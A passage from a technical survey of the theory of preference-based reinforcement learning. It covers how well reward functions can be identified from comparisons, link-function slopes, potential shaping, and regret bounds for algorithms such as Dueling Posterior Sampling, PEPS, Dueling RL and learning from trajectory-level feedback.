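To rule out such cases, Xu and colleagues assume a direct connection between win rates and values. For some constant $C_0>0$, whenever $\pi$ has a higher value than $\pi'$ from a state $s$ at step $h$,

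$$\Pr(\pi \succ \pi' \text{ from } s)-\tfrac12 \;\ge\; C_0\big(V_h^{\pi}(s)-V_h^{\pi'}(s)\big).$$

The policy with the highest expected return is then the Condorcet winner. The condition holds if the labeller's link function is linear in the difference between two trajectories' returns, or if the Bradley–Terry–Luce model applies directly to the values of policies. It can fail under the usual assumption that the model applies to individual trajectories. For example, the safe policy's win rate of 0.573 at scale 3 violates it.

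### Agreement under deterministic transitions

These disagreements all need random outcomes. If transitions are deterministic and both episodes begin in the same state, a deterministic policy produces the same trajectory every time. Comparing two such policies means comparing two fixed returns, so under the reward-based model

$$\Pr(\pi \succ \pi')=\sigma\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi')\big).$$

Since $\sigma$ is increasing and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, this probability exceeds one half exactly when $\pi$ has the higher return. The best policy therefore beats every worse one, whatever the shape of the link. It also beats worse randomized policies, because none of their trajectories has a higher return than its own. Wang and colleagues note that in this case the von Neumann winner is also the optimal policy.

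The agreement holds for the best policy but not for every pair of policies. In a deterministic environment, a policy that chooses a trajectory worth 3 with probability 0.4 and one worth 0 with probability 0.6 reproduces the risky policy, and it can lose to a worse policy in the same way. A learner that is still exploring often runs such policies.

When a chatbot writes a single reply token by token, the transitions are deterministic because each new token just extends the text. Over a whole conversation the transitions are random, since users answer the same question differently. Win rates are therefore more reliable for identifying the best single reply than the best way to conduct a whole conversation.

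### When the labels fit more than one answer

When outcomes are random, the learner has to know how much better one trajectory is than another, and it may be unable to learn this even from unlimited comparisons. Wang and colleagues prove this in two lemmas, using examples in which the learner knows every transition probability and every preference probability exactly. From the starting state, action $b$ always leads to $s_2$, while action $a$ leads at random to $s_1$ or $s_3$. The labeller's preferences depend only on the final state.

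Lemma 2 concerns an unknown link. The labeller prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. A logistic link explains these numbers if the three states are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight pieces explains them equally well,

$$\sigma_2(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12+x & 0\le x\le 0.3\\ 0.8+0.516\,(x-0.3) & x>0.3\end{cases}\qquad \sigma_2(-x)=1-\sigma_2(x),$$

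if the states are worth 0.2, 0 and −0.3. (The formula is needed only for differences up to 0.5.) Any increasing link implies that the gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ is wider than the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$, because 0.8 is more than 0.7, but the labels do not show how much wider. Under the logistic link, $a$ is better than $b$ if it reaches $s_1$ with probability above 0.621. Under the other link, the threshold is 0.6. If the true probability is 0.61, the best action is $b$ in one case and $a$ in the other, and no further data can settle the matter. (The printed proof has 0.39 for $s_1$ and 0.61 for $s_3$, which makes $b$ best under both links. The argument works once the two numbers change places.)

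In this example, the wrong action lowers the return by only about 1 per cent of the range of returns. The lemma proves that a learner who does not know the link cannot always identify the best policy, but it does not prove that this ignorance leads to a large loss of return.

Lemma 3 shows that knowing the link does not help if it is flat. Suppose the labeller never errs, so that $s_1$ always beats $s_2$ and $s_2$ always beats $s_3$. Returns of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these labels, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. If $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, its expected return is −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, while $b$ returns 0 in both. Choosing the wrong action now loses a sixth of the range of returns. Noise-free labels give only the order of the outcomes, which does not determine the expected return of a gamble.

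These lemmas are why it is standard to assume that the learner knows the link and that its slope constant $\alpha$ is positive. Recent theorems still rely on a known link. For example, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves regret bounds for a very general class of rewards and transitions, but assumes the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

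A learner can still make progress with an unknown link function if the labeller can judge several trajectories at once. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this setting.

1. It changes the current policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. It runs the old and the new policy $D$ times each and asks the labeller which batch has the higher average return.
3. It repeats this with $N$ pairs of batches and takes a majority vote.
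4. It moves the parameters in the chosen direction if the new policy won the vote, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The algorithm needs only the sign of the difference in value, so it never has to invert the link function. Averaging over a batch of trajectories reduces the effect of chance. In the earlier example, an error-free labeller prefers the safe policy to the risky one 60 per cent of the time when comparing single trajectories, 38 per cent with batches of ten, and about 9 per cent with batches of a hundred.

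This avoids Lemma 2 by changing the question put to the labeller, but the algorithm may fail to separate policies whose values differ by less than roughly $H/\sqrt{D}$. The theorem guarantees only a policy that small parameter changes cannot improve much, which may not be the best policy overall. Zhang and Ying also acknowledge that people may be unable to average the quality of many trajectories accurately.

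The Sign-SZPO experiments used single trajectories from two simulated robots. On one of them, HalfCheetah, replacing a logistic labeller with a linear one reduced the method's final return from 1,589 to 1,542. The same change reduced the return of a similar method that assumed a logistic link from 1,734 to 1,346. But the robots' transitions were mostly deterministic, so the experiments provide little evidence about the random outcomes behind the two lemmas.

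### The flattening of the link

The logistic curve is never completely flat, so Lemma 3 does not apply to it. If the returns lie in a bounded range, $\alpha$ is positive and the preference probabilities do determine every difference in return. The difficulty is the number of labels it takes to measure them. The slope is

$$\sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big),$$

which is close to $e^{-|x|}$ for large differences.

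| Difference in return | Chance that the worse trajectory wins | Slope $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 490 |
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

Inverting the link multiplies errors by up to $1/\alpha$, so the usual bound on sampling error requires about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)^2$ labels to estimate a difference in return to within $\varepsilon$. This introduces a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ into the theorem. The factor appears, for instance, in the query bound of Wang and colleagues' Preference-to-Reward reduction, which converts comparisons into approximate rewards. For a logistic link of scale $\eta$ and returns between 0 and $H$, they give $\alpha$ as being of order $\eta e^{-\eta H}$. The factor is therefore of order $e^{2\eta H}/\eta^2$,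 which is exponential in the range of returns and, if each step can earn a reward of up to 1, in the length of the episode.

Squaring $\alpha$ overstates the number of labels needed. Labels that almost always come out the same way have little variance, and for the logistic link (at scale 1) the variance of a label is exactly the slope. Using this fact in the analysis lowers the requirement to about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ labels. At a difference of 10, it falls from $4.9 \times 10^8/\varepsilon^2$ to $2.2 \times 10^4/\varepsilon^2$. The requirement still grows exponentially with the difference, but with half the exponent.

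A noisier labeller helps only up to a point, because a low $\eta$ flattens the whole curve. For a fixed range of returns, the curve's smallest slope is largest when the labeller prefers the best trajectory to the worst about 82 per cent of the time. A labeller more reliable than this makes the worst-case bound larger.

### Choosing what to compare against

The worst case in the table arises when the learner compares trajectories that are far apart in value, and the learner has some control over which trajectories it compares. Suppose one trajectory is worth 10 and another 9. If the labeller compares them directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and a hundred labels will almost certainly show which is better. Suppose instead that the labeller compares each with a poor trajectory worth 0. The poor trajectory wins about once in 22,000 comparisons with the first and once in 8,100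 with the second. Even with 100,000 labels for each pair, it would win only about 5 times against the first and 12 times against the second, which is weak evidence of a difference.

The Preference-to-Reward reduction compares trajectories with a single fixed one, generated by random actions. All estimated returns therefore have a common zero. But a random trajectory is likely to be poor, so as the learner improves, winning the comparison gives it less information.

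If trajectories of intermediate quality are available, the learner can measure a large difference in stages. Ten pairs of neighbouring trajectories, each differing by 1, span a total difference of 10. If each estimate may be off by $\varepsilon/10$, the same sampling bound gives a total of about $26{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ labels, compared with $490$ million$/\varepsilon^2$ for the single large comparison. The number of labels then grows as a power of the range instead of exponentially. This does not work if every trajectory is either excellent or worthless.

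Wang and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that local slopes at the differences a learner encounters could replace the global constant $\alpha$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the exponential factor for language models that give single replies. Its algorithm periodically replaces the policy it compares against with a better one.

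### Which ambiguities in the reward matter

Even a learner that knew every difference in return exactly could not determine the rewards, because adding the same constant to every return leaves the differences unchanged. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed rewards, generally cannot be applied to preferences. But the constant alone is not a serious obstacle, because it changes the expected return of every policy equally, and a learner can remove it by setting the return of one reference trajectory to zero.

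The division of a return among the steps is also open. Take any function $\Phi_h(s)$ of the step and state, and replace the rewards by

$$r'_h = r_h(s_h,a_h)+\Phi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\Phi_h(s_h).$$

The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for the first and the last. If $\Phi$ is zero after the final step and equal to the same number $k$ in every starting state, each return falls by exactly $k$. This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*. In the laptop conversation, suppose the only reward is 1 when the machine starts. Setting $\Phi=0.4$ from the moment the user describes the warning light gives the chatbot 0.4 for obtaining the description and 0.6 for the repair. If the repair fails, the chatbot loses the 0.4. Every conversation has the same return as before, so comparing whole conversations cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

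Potential shaping also changes all expected returns by the same amount, so it does not affect which policy is best. The credit assignment problem therefore has no unique answer here, and finding the best policy does not require one, although an early reward for a good question may make that policy easier to find. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that if the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to rewards that no trajectory can reach. Their result is for episodes with no fixed end and discounted later rewards.

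Noise-free comparisons leave the more harmful ambiguity of Lemma 3. Stretching the gaps between returns unevenly can change which policy is best, even if the order of the returns stays the same, whereas multiplying all rewards by a positive number cannot. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noisy comparisons as more informative than noise-free ones, because one can infer the size of each difference from how often mistakes occur. They add that this depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

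Comparisons between lotteries can reveal how much returns differ, even if the labeller makes no mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that if people choose between lotteries by expected return, for example between a certain return of 1 and a 40 per cent chance of 3, their choices determine the reward function up to potential shaping, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable transitions. None of these affects the best policy in the same environment. Zhang and Ying's large batches approximate such lotteries with samples.

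Another approach assumes that people judge the decisions in a trajectory instead of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that labellers prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one closer to optimal behaviour. The paper proves that this model makes the reward function identifiable with or without noise. A labeller who disregarded luck in this way would approve of the risky policy even in an episode where it returned 0. But they would already have to know the odds and the best available action, which is a demanding requirement in the tasks where people use preferences.

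Adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless when all episodes have $H$ steps, but it can matter if their lengths differ. Suppose each turn of the laptop conversation has a reward of $-1$, so the chatbot should finish quickly. Adding 2 per turn changes that reward to $+1$, so the chatbot should keep the user talking. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes such a constant shift as an identifiability problem for models based on the rewards within a segment. Comparing conversations of different lengths would reveal the shift.

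Having several objectives adds further ambiguity. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the labeller declare two trajectories incomparable when, for example, one is faster and the other safer. In their model, sufficiently varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives, so a learner can still find the best policy for that sum. With two objectives, the labels do not determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same labels. Anyone who later wanted to give safety more weight could not be sure which part of the learned reward represented it.

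The reward in a state that no trajectory can reach doesn't affect which policy is best until the environment changes. If a chatbot learns a reward function from conversations about one kind of laptop and then uses it for another, it may enter states that no labeller could have judged. The comparisons don't constrain the rewards in those states, so the policy that looks best may depend entirely on how the learning algorithm happened to assign them.

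## 2020–2022: the first regret bounds for compared trajectories

A learner that knows the link function can in principle find the best policy from comparisons, provided the link is steep enough to invert. The first bounds on how much data this takes appeared in preprints from 2019 onwards and in print from 2020. Most of them start from a simple way of writing the return. Let $r$ be the vector of rewards for all $SA$ pairs of a state and an action, and let $x(\tau)$ count how often a trajectory visits each pair. Then

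$$R(\tau)=r^\top x(\tau).$$

An MDP may have $10^{15}$ policies, but their values all depend on the same $SA$ unknown rewards. A label comparing two trajectories is therefore evidence about every policy that visits the states and actions in them.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret guarantee of this kind. They assume a small MDP and a linear link,

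$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\tfrac12+r^\top\big(x(\tau_1)-x(\tau_2)\big),$$

so two returns can differ by at most one half. If a win counts as $+\tfrac12$ and a loss as $-\tfrac12$, the average label equals the difference in return. For example, suppose one laptop conversation has two questions and one proposed repair, and another has one question and two repairs. If the first wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the average label is 0.2, which suggests that a question is worth 0.2 more than a repair.

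The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. It keeps one probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and another over the possible reward vectors.
2. It draws a complete environment from these distributions and solves the Bellman equation for it, which gives the first policy. A second, independent draw gives the second policy.
3. It runs each policy for one episode and receives a label $y_i$.
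4. It updates both distributions. The one over rewards has its centre at the regression estimate

$$\hat r=M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $x_i$ is the difference between the two count vectors in round $i$, and its spread is proportional to $M^{-1}$.

If past comparisons provide little information about an action, the learner's distribution over its reward is wide. Eventually the learner draws a high reward for that action and tries it. As data accumulate, the policies chosen from both draws approach the best policy, so neither side of the duel keeps adding regret.

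Novoseller and colleagues state that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones. This can hold only up to a constant added to every reward, because such a constant does not affect comparisons between trajectories of equal length.

The regret bound grows like $S\sqrt{AHT\log A}$, up to a constant. The proof bounds the ratio of the squared expected regret in a round to the information that the round provides about which policy is best. In the limit, this ratio is at most $SA/2$. There are $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, so the learner can gain at most $SH\log A$ information in total, and the bound on the ratio then limits the total regret. The usual proofs for linear bandits did not apply, because both trajectories add regret but only their difference yields information.

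The guarantee is Bayesian, so it averages over environments drawn from the learner's prior and permits poor results in unlikely ones. It is also asymptotic. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the rate is about $90\sqrt T$, but the theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before it holds. Xu and colleagues object that this initial phase could be exponentially long in $H$. Novoseller and colleagues expect it to be short in practice, because the learner observes transitions directly but has to infer rewards from single bits. Their argument is plausible for environments that are easy to explore, but it is not a proof.

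In simulations, the method performed nearly as well as a similar algorithm that received every numerical reward. One of the test environments, RiverSwim, has a small reward that is easy to find and a larger one that takes persistence to reach. Most versions did best there when the labels were moderately noisy, because near-perfect labels made it harder to give up the small reward.

### Duels at every state

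Xu and colleagues obtained guarantees for a finite number of episodes without estimating rewards. There are too many policies to treat each one as an arm, but each state has only $A$ actions. If the learner already has a good policy for the later steps, choosing an action in a state is an ordinary dueling bandit problem. The approach assumes that win rates track values through the constant $C_0$, since otherwise there may be no unique best policy. It also requires a labeller who can compare partial trajectories that start in the same state.

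Their first algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search, requires a simulator that can start from any state.

1. It begins with the states of the last step and works backwards.
2. At each state it starts a dueling bandit algorithm whose arms are the $A$ actions.
3. To duel two actions, it takes each one from that state, follows the policy already found for the later steps, and asks the labeller which continuation was better.
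4. It stores the winning action and moves on to the next state.

Errors add up over $H$ steps, so each duel has to find an action within about $\varepsilon/H$ of the best. A good dueling algorithm needs roughly $A(H/\varepsilon)^2$ comparisons for this, and repeating it at $S$ states takes

$$\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons},$$

up to a logarithm and a factor of $1/C_0^2$. The number of simulator steps is $H$ times larger. Consider again the MDP with 2 actions, 5 states and 10 steps. Xu and colleagues count a state separately at each step, so $S$ is 50. With returns of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a million comparisons. That is a great deal of work for human labellers, but Interleaved Filter would have needed $10^{15}$ comparisons for its first pass alone. The known lower bound is $SA/\varepsilon^2$, or 10,000 comparisons, so a better algorithm might need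 up to a hundred times fewer.

Without a simulator, the learner must reach a state before it can compare actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) takes each state in turn and sets an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns to collect. On each arrival, the learner takes one of the two actions that the dueling algorithm has selected for comparison, then follows its current policy to the end. After two arrivals, it requests a label. This solves the combination lock, because the learner can reach the last position without any labels. If no policy reaches a state often, the learner collects few comparisons there, but a mistake in such a state also has little effect on the policy's overall performance.

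Xu and colleagues analyse two versions of PEPS. The first needs $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, as with a simulator, and

$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{S^4AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

steps in the environment. The second reduces the first term to $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ but needs $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. In the example, this lowers the first term from 5 billion to 50 million and raises the number of comparisons from one million to five million. However, both versions share the second term, which is 125 billion. The second version therefore uses five times as many labels to save about 4 per cent of the steps, and its advantage appears only at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$.

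PEPS has no regret bound. It is designed to visit every state, including bad ones, and Xu and colleagues left regret analysis to future work.

### Dueling RL

Pacchiano and colleagues proved a regret bound for finite $T$, using the logistic link and a wider class of rewards. They assume that every trajectory $\tau$ has a known vector $\phi(\tau)$ of $d$ features and a score $\phi(\tau)^\top w^\star$, where the learner does not know the weights $w^\star$. Visit counts are one choice of features, with $d=SA$.

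Features can also describe a trajectory as a whole. Suppose a cleaning robot's state is the room it is in, and the labeller cares about how many different rooms it cleans. Only the first visit to the kitchen raises the score, so no fixed reward for being in the kitchen can represent this preference. A reward that depends on earlier states in this way is *non-Markovian*. The best action may then depend on which rooms the robot has already visited, so Pacchiano and colleagues let policies use the entire history of the episode.

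When the transition probabilities are known, the learner can calculate the expected features $\phi(\pi)$ of any policy. Each round of the algorithm then has four steps.

1. It fits the weights to all past labels by logistic regression on the differences in features, and restricts the result $\hat w$ to a known maximum size.
2. It keeps every policy that might still be the best. A policy $\pi$ stays in this set if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

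$$\big(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big)^\top\hat w+\gamma_t\,\big\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big\|_{V^{-1}}\ge 0.$$

3. From this set it chooses the two policies with the largest $\|\phi(\pi^1)-\phi(\pi^2)\|_{V^{-1}}$.
4. It runs both, receives a label and updates the matrix $V$.

Here $\|v\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top V^{-1}v}$ measures how uncertain the learner is about the combination of features $v$, and $\gamma_t$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The best policy stays in the set with high probability, so the regret of either chosen policy is at most a multiple of its uncertainty relative to the best policy. That uncertainty cannot exceed the uncertainty between the chosen pair, which shrinks quickly because the learner always compares the most uncertain pair.

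When the transitions are unknown, the learner computes expected features from its estimated transition probabilities. It adds a bonus for each state-action pair that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that pair. The bonus keeps more policies in the candidate set and favours those that lead to rarely visited pairs.

In their summary, Pacchiano and colleagues give the two regret bounds as

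$$\widetilde O\big(SHd\log(T/\delta)\sqrt T\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \widetilde O\big((\sqrt d+H^2+S)\sqrt{dT}+\sqrt{SATH}\big),$$

the first for known and the second for unknown transitions. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and visit counts as features, so $d=50$. Without logarithms the first bound is $5{,}000\sqrt T$. In the second, $\sqrt d+H^2+S$ is about 117, which gives $828\sqrt T$, and the last term adds $22\sqrt T$, for a total of $850\sqrt T$. The easier problem thus has the larger bound. This cannot reflect its real difficulty, because a learner that knows the transitions can always ignore them.

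The theorems themselves are different. For known transitions, the regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, with no dependence on the number of states or actions. This nearly matches the best possible rate for linear bandits. For unknown transitions it is

$$\widetilde O\big(\kappa d\sqrt T+H^2\sqrt{SAdT}+H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}\big).$$

If scores differ by at most 1, $\kappa$ is about 5.1, and the two bounds become about $255\sqrt T$ and $10{,}300\sqrt T$, now in a sensible order. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes about 72 million rounds under the summary's bound for unknown transitions and about 10.5 billion under the theorem's. Even these figures treat the maximum sizes of $\phi$ and $w^\star$ as constants, although the length of a vector of visit counts can reach $H$.

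Pacchiano and colleagues also show that regret in scores and regret in win probabilities agree up to a constant factor. This result defines the chance that one policy beats another by applying the link to their expected scores. When outcomes are random, that value differs from the chance that a trajectory from one policy beats a trajectory from the other, as the example of the safe and risky policies showed. The regret bound for scores does not depend on this definition.

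The logistic regression is easy to compute, but steps 2 and 3 are not. Step 2 compares every policy with every other. In the example, there are about $2\times10^{16}$ possible histories by the tenth step, and a history-dependent policy chooses an action for each. If rewards simply add up over steps, memoryless policies are enough, but there are still $5^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{70}$. Step 3 maximizes a distance between two expected feature vectors. This distance is not a sum over steps, so the learner cannot maximize it by working backwards with the Bellman equation. Dueling RL therefore establishes how much data is enough, but does not give a practical way to learn from it. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, call the method intractable even for tabular MDPs.

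### One total reward per episode

A related line of work studies the credit assignment problem without comparisons. At the end of each episode, the learner sees the states and actions it visited and the total reward, but not the reward for any single step. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) showed that least squares on visit counts can recover the missing rewards.

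Suppose every question in the laptop conversation has the same reward $q$ and every proposed repair has the same reward $p$. Three conversations each receive a noisy total of these rewards.

| Questions | Repairs | Observed total | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The first two rows alone would give $q=0.2$ and $p=0.3$, but these values predict 0.9 for the third conversation. The least-squares fit minimizes the total squared error across all the rows and gives $q=0.13$ and $p=0.38$. The learner has now assigned a reward to each kind of reply, although no one scored individual replies.

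This works because the mix of replies varies. If every conversation had one question and two repairs, the totals would determine only $q+2p$. The learner could then predict the totals of further conversations with the same mix, but could not decide whether to ask more questions. The matrix $M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, now built from the counts of single trajectories, records which mixes the learner has tried.

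If the transitions are known, each policy has a vector $d_\pi$ of expected visit counts and a value of $d_\pi^\top r$. The problem is then a linear bandit in which choosing a policy means choosing a vector. An optimistic learner would pick the policy with the largest value of

$$d_\pi^\top\hat r+\ell\,\|d_\pi\|_{M^{-1}},$$

where $\ell$ sets the width of the confidence interval. As in Dueling RL, the second term is not a sum over steps, and maximizing such a function is in general NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known. Efroni and colleagues replace it with random noise. They draw a vector with covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$ and add it to $\hat r$. The result is again a list of rewards, one for each state-action pair, so the Bellman equation gives the best policy for it quickly. For unknown transitions they also add a bonus for rarely visited pairs, and they call this version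 UCBVI-TS.

The next table gives their bounds, with the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ for 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

| Method | Transitions | Regret, without logarithms | Factor | Computation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | known | $SAH\sqrt T$ | 500 | NP-hard in general |
| Random noise | known | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt T$ | 3,536 | about 130,000 operations |
| UCBVI-TS | unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 35,355 | about 130,000 operations |

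A computer performs 130,000 operations in well under a second, so the switch to random noise makes the method practical. But it also multiplies the regret bound by seven, and unknown transitions multiply it by another ten. With unknown transitions, the bound guarantees an average regret of 1, on returns of up to 10, after 1.25 billion episodes. The leading term of the best bound for visible per-step rewards, $H\sqrt{SAT}$, reaches that level after 5,000. Much of this gap may come from the proof, and Efroni and colleagues left open whether the extra factors are necessary.

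*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives a single success-or-failure label for each trajectory $\tau$, such as whether a robot has folded the clothes. The probability of success is a logistic function of $\phi(\tau)^\top w^\star$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature vector and $w^\star$ is an unknown parameter vector. The learner tries to maximize the expected number of successes.

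This objective can require memory even if the features add up over the steps. Suppose that at the last step the robot can play safe, which leaves its score unchanged, or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If its score so far is −3, gambling raises the chance of success from 5 to 14 per cent, but if its score is +3, gambling lowers the chance from 95 to 86 per cent. The right action therefore depends on the score so far, which the robot may not be able to infer from the current state. Dueling RL avoids this complication when features add up, because it maximizes the expected score itself.

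The regret bound of Chatterji and colleagues grows like $\sqrt T$ but contains a term of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,d^{7/2}\sqrt T$. With one feature for each state, action and step, $d$ is 500 in the running example, and the bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $10^{19}$. The result shows that learning from one bit per episode is possible without exponential dependence on $S$, $A$ or $d$. An efficient algorithm also requires that features add up over the steps and that policies can explore every direction in feature space.

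Chatterji and colleagues regard their success-or-failure labels as weaker than preferences, while Pacchiano and colleagues argue that comparisons make the problem harder. Both views have some merit. Comparisons can provide the same information as success-or-failure labels if the learner compares every new trajectory with one fixed trajectory. But if it has to run a poor policy each time to produce that reference, its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

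### Larger state spaces and coarser feedback

Visit counts help little when there are too many states to list. In a *linear MDP*, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large. Cassel and colleagues extended learning from total rewards to this case. Least squares still works for the rewards, since the total is linear in the features collected over the $H$ steps. Planning is harder because the estimated transition probabilities can be negative or add up to more than 1, and errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

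Cassel and colleagues limit every estimated value to a range that is symmetric around zero and wider than the standard range of 0 to $H$. The standard range would bias the random noise that the learner relies on for exploration. They also draw several noise vectors, compute a policy for each, and run the policy with the highest estimated value. A single draw overestimates the best achievable value only with some constant probability. If that probability is 0.15, the chance that none of 50 draws overestimates it is about 0.0003. The computation takes only a logarithmic factor longer than with visible rewards.

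Their regret bound is $\sqrt{d^5H^7T}$, up to logarithmic factors. They call it near-optimal because it grows as $\sqrt T$, but the other factors are large. With $d=H=10$, the bound is $10^6\sqrt T$, so it guarantees an average regret of 1, a tenth of the maximum return, only after $10^{12}$ episodes.

Cassel and colleagues also gave the first guarantee in this setting for *policy optimization*, which improves a policy in small steps and is common in the training of language models. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) improved the tabular results. It allows an adversary to change the losses between episodes and, for known transitions, proves regret of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ with a matching lower bound. The method estimates the expected total loss of episodes that pass through a given state and action. The expected loss before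 reaching the state is the same for every action taken there, so differences between these totals show which action leads to lower loss afterward. The regret bound equals the best known one for policy optimization with visible per-step losses, so existing bounds for these methods show no increase in regret from hiding the individual losses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies episodes divided into $m$ equal segments, with feedback on each one. According to the summary of its results in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026), the effect of using more segments depends on the type of feedback. If the learner sees the total of each segment, neither the upper nor the lower bound depends on $m$. If it sees a success-or-failure label for each segment, both bounds contain a factor exponential in $H/m$. For $H=10$,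 and with a constant of 1 in the exponent, going from one segment to five reduces this factor from about 22,000 to 7. Shorter segments help with labels because the logistic curve flattens for large totals, and the smaller totals of short segments stay on its steeper part.

Zhuo and colleagues also study a learner that sees the total reward but not the states it visited. It can still achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, but the factor in front is roughly $(Ak)^H$, where $k$ is the number of states per step. They prove that a factor of $A^{H/2}$ is unavoidable, even with two states per step. With 5 actions and 10 steps, this factor is 3,125, and since their returns are at most 1, any algorithm needs about a billion episodes to reach an average regret of 0.1. Polynomial bounds for total-reward and comparison feedback are therefore possible only because the learner observes the states it visits.

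### The reliance on known features

All the works that estimate rewards assume that the return, or the score inside the logistic function, is linear in features specified in advance. Xu and colleagues do not estimate rewards, but their method holds a separate duel at every state and so requires a small number of states.

Neither assumption suits a chatbot whose state is the entire dialogue so far. No state occurs twice in a conversation, and few recur in other conversations, so a regression on visit counts learns almost nothing it can reuse. For a linear model, someone would have to supply features such as "asked about the warning light". If the labeller also cares about politeness and no feature captures it, the model is wrong, and more labels may not correct the error. Chen and colleagues later replaced the linear form with general function classes, for both outcome labels and comparisons.

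## 2022–2023: large state spaces and reductions to ordinary reinforcement learning

Theorists can replace tables of states and hand-picked features with a more general *function class*, a set of candidate functions such as all those a neural network of a certain shape can compute. They then assume *realizability*, meaning that the true function belongs to the class.

By 2022 theorists had many methods for learning from numerical rewards in large state spaces, but these did not carry over directly to comparisons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Human-in-the-loop*. Most of the methods estimate values through the Bellman equation, which needs a reward at every step, and a preference-based learner does not receive these rewards. As in Dueling RL, the best policy may also need to remember what happened earlier in the episode, and the ordinary methods do not produce policies that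 do this.

### How many surprises a function class can hold

The size of a function class is a poor measure of how hard it is to explore. Suppose exactly one of the $2^{50}$ sequences of 50 binary choices has a return of 1 and all others have a return of 0. There are then $2^{50}$ possible return functions, but the logarithm of that number, which is what usually appears in a bound, is only about 35. Yet a learner that tries one sequence after another will almost always see a 0, and each 0 rules out only one possible function.

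The *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this difficulty. An input $x$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad |f(x)-g(x)|\ge\varepsilon .$$

The two functions nearly agree on the earlier inputs but differ at $x$, so the values at the earlier inputs may not predict the value at $x$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, for some common threshold of at least $\varepsilon$. It is about $N$ for a table of $N$ unrelated numbers, and about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor, for linear functions of $d$ features. In the example with one successful sequence, it is $2^{50}-1$.

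### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

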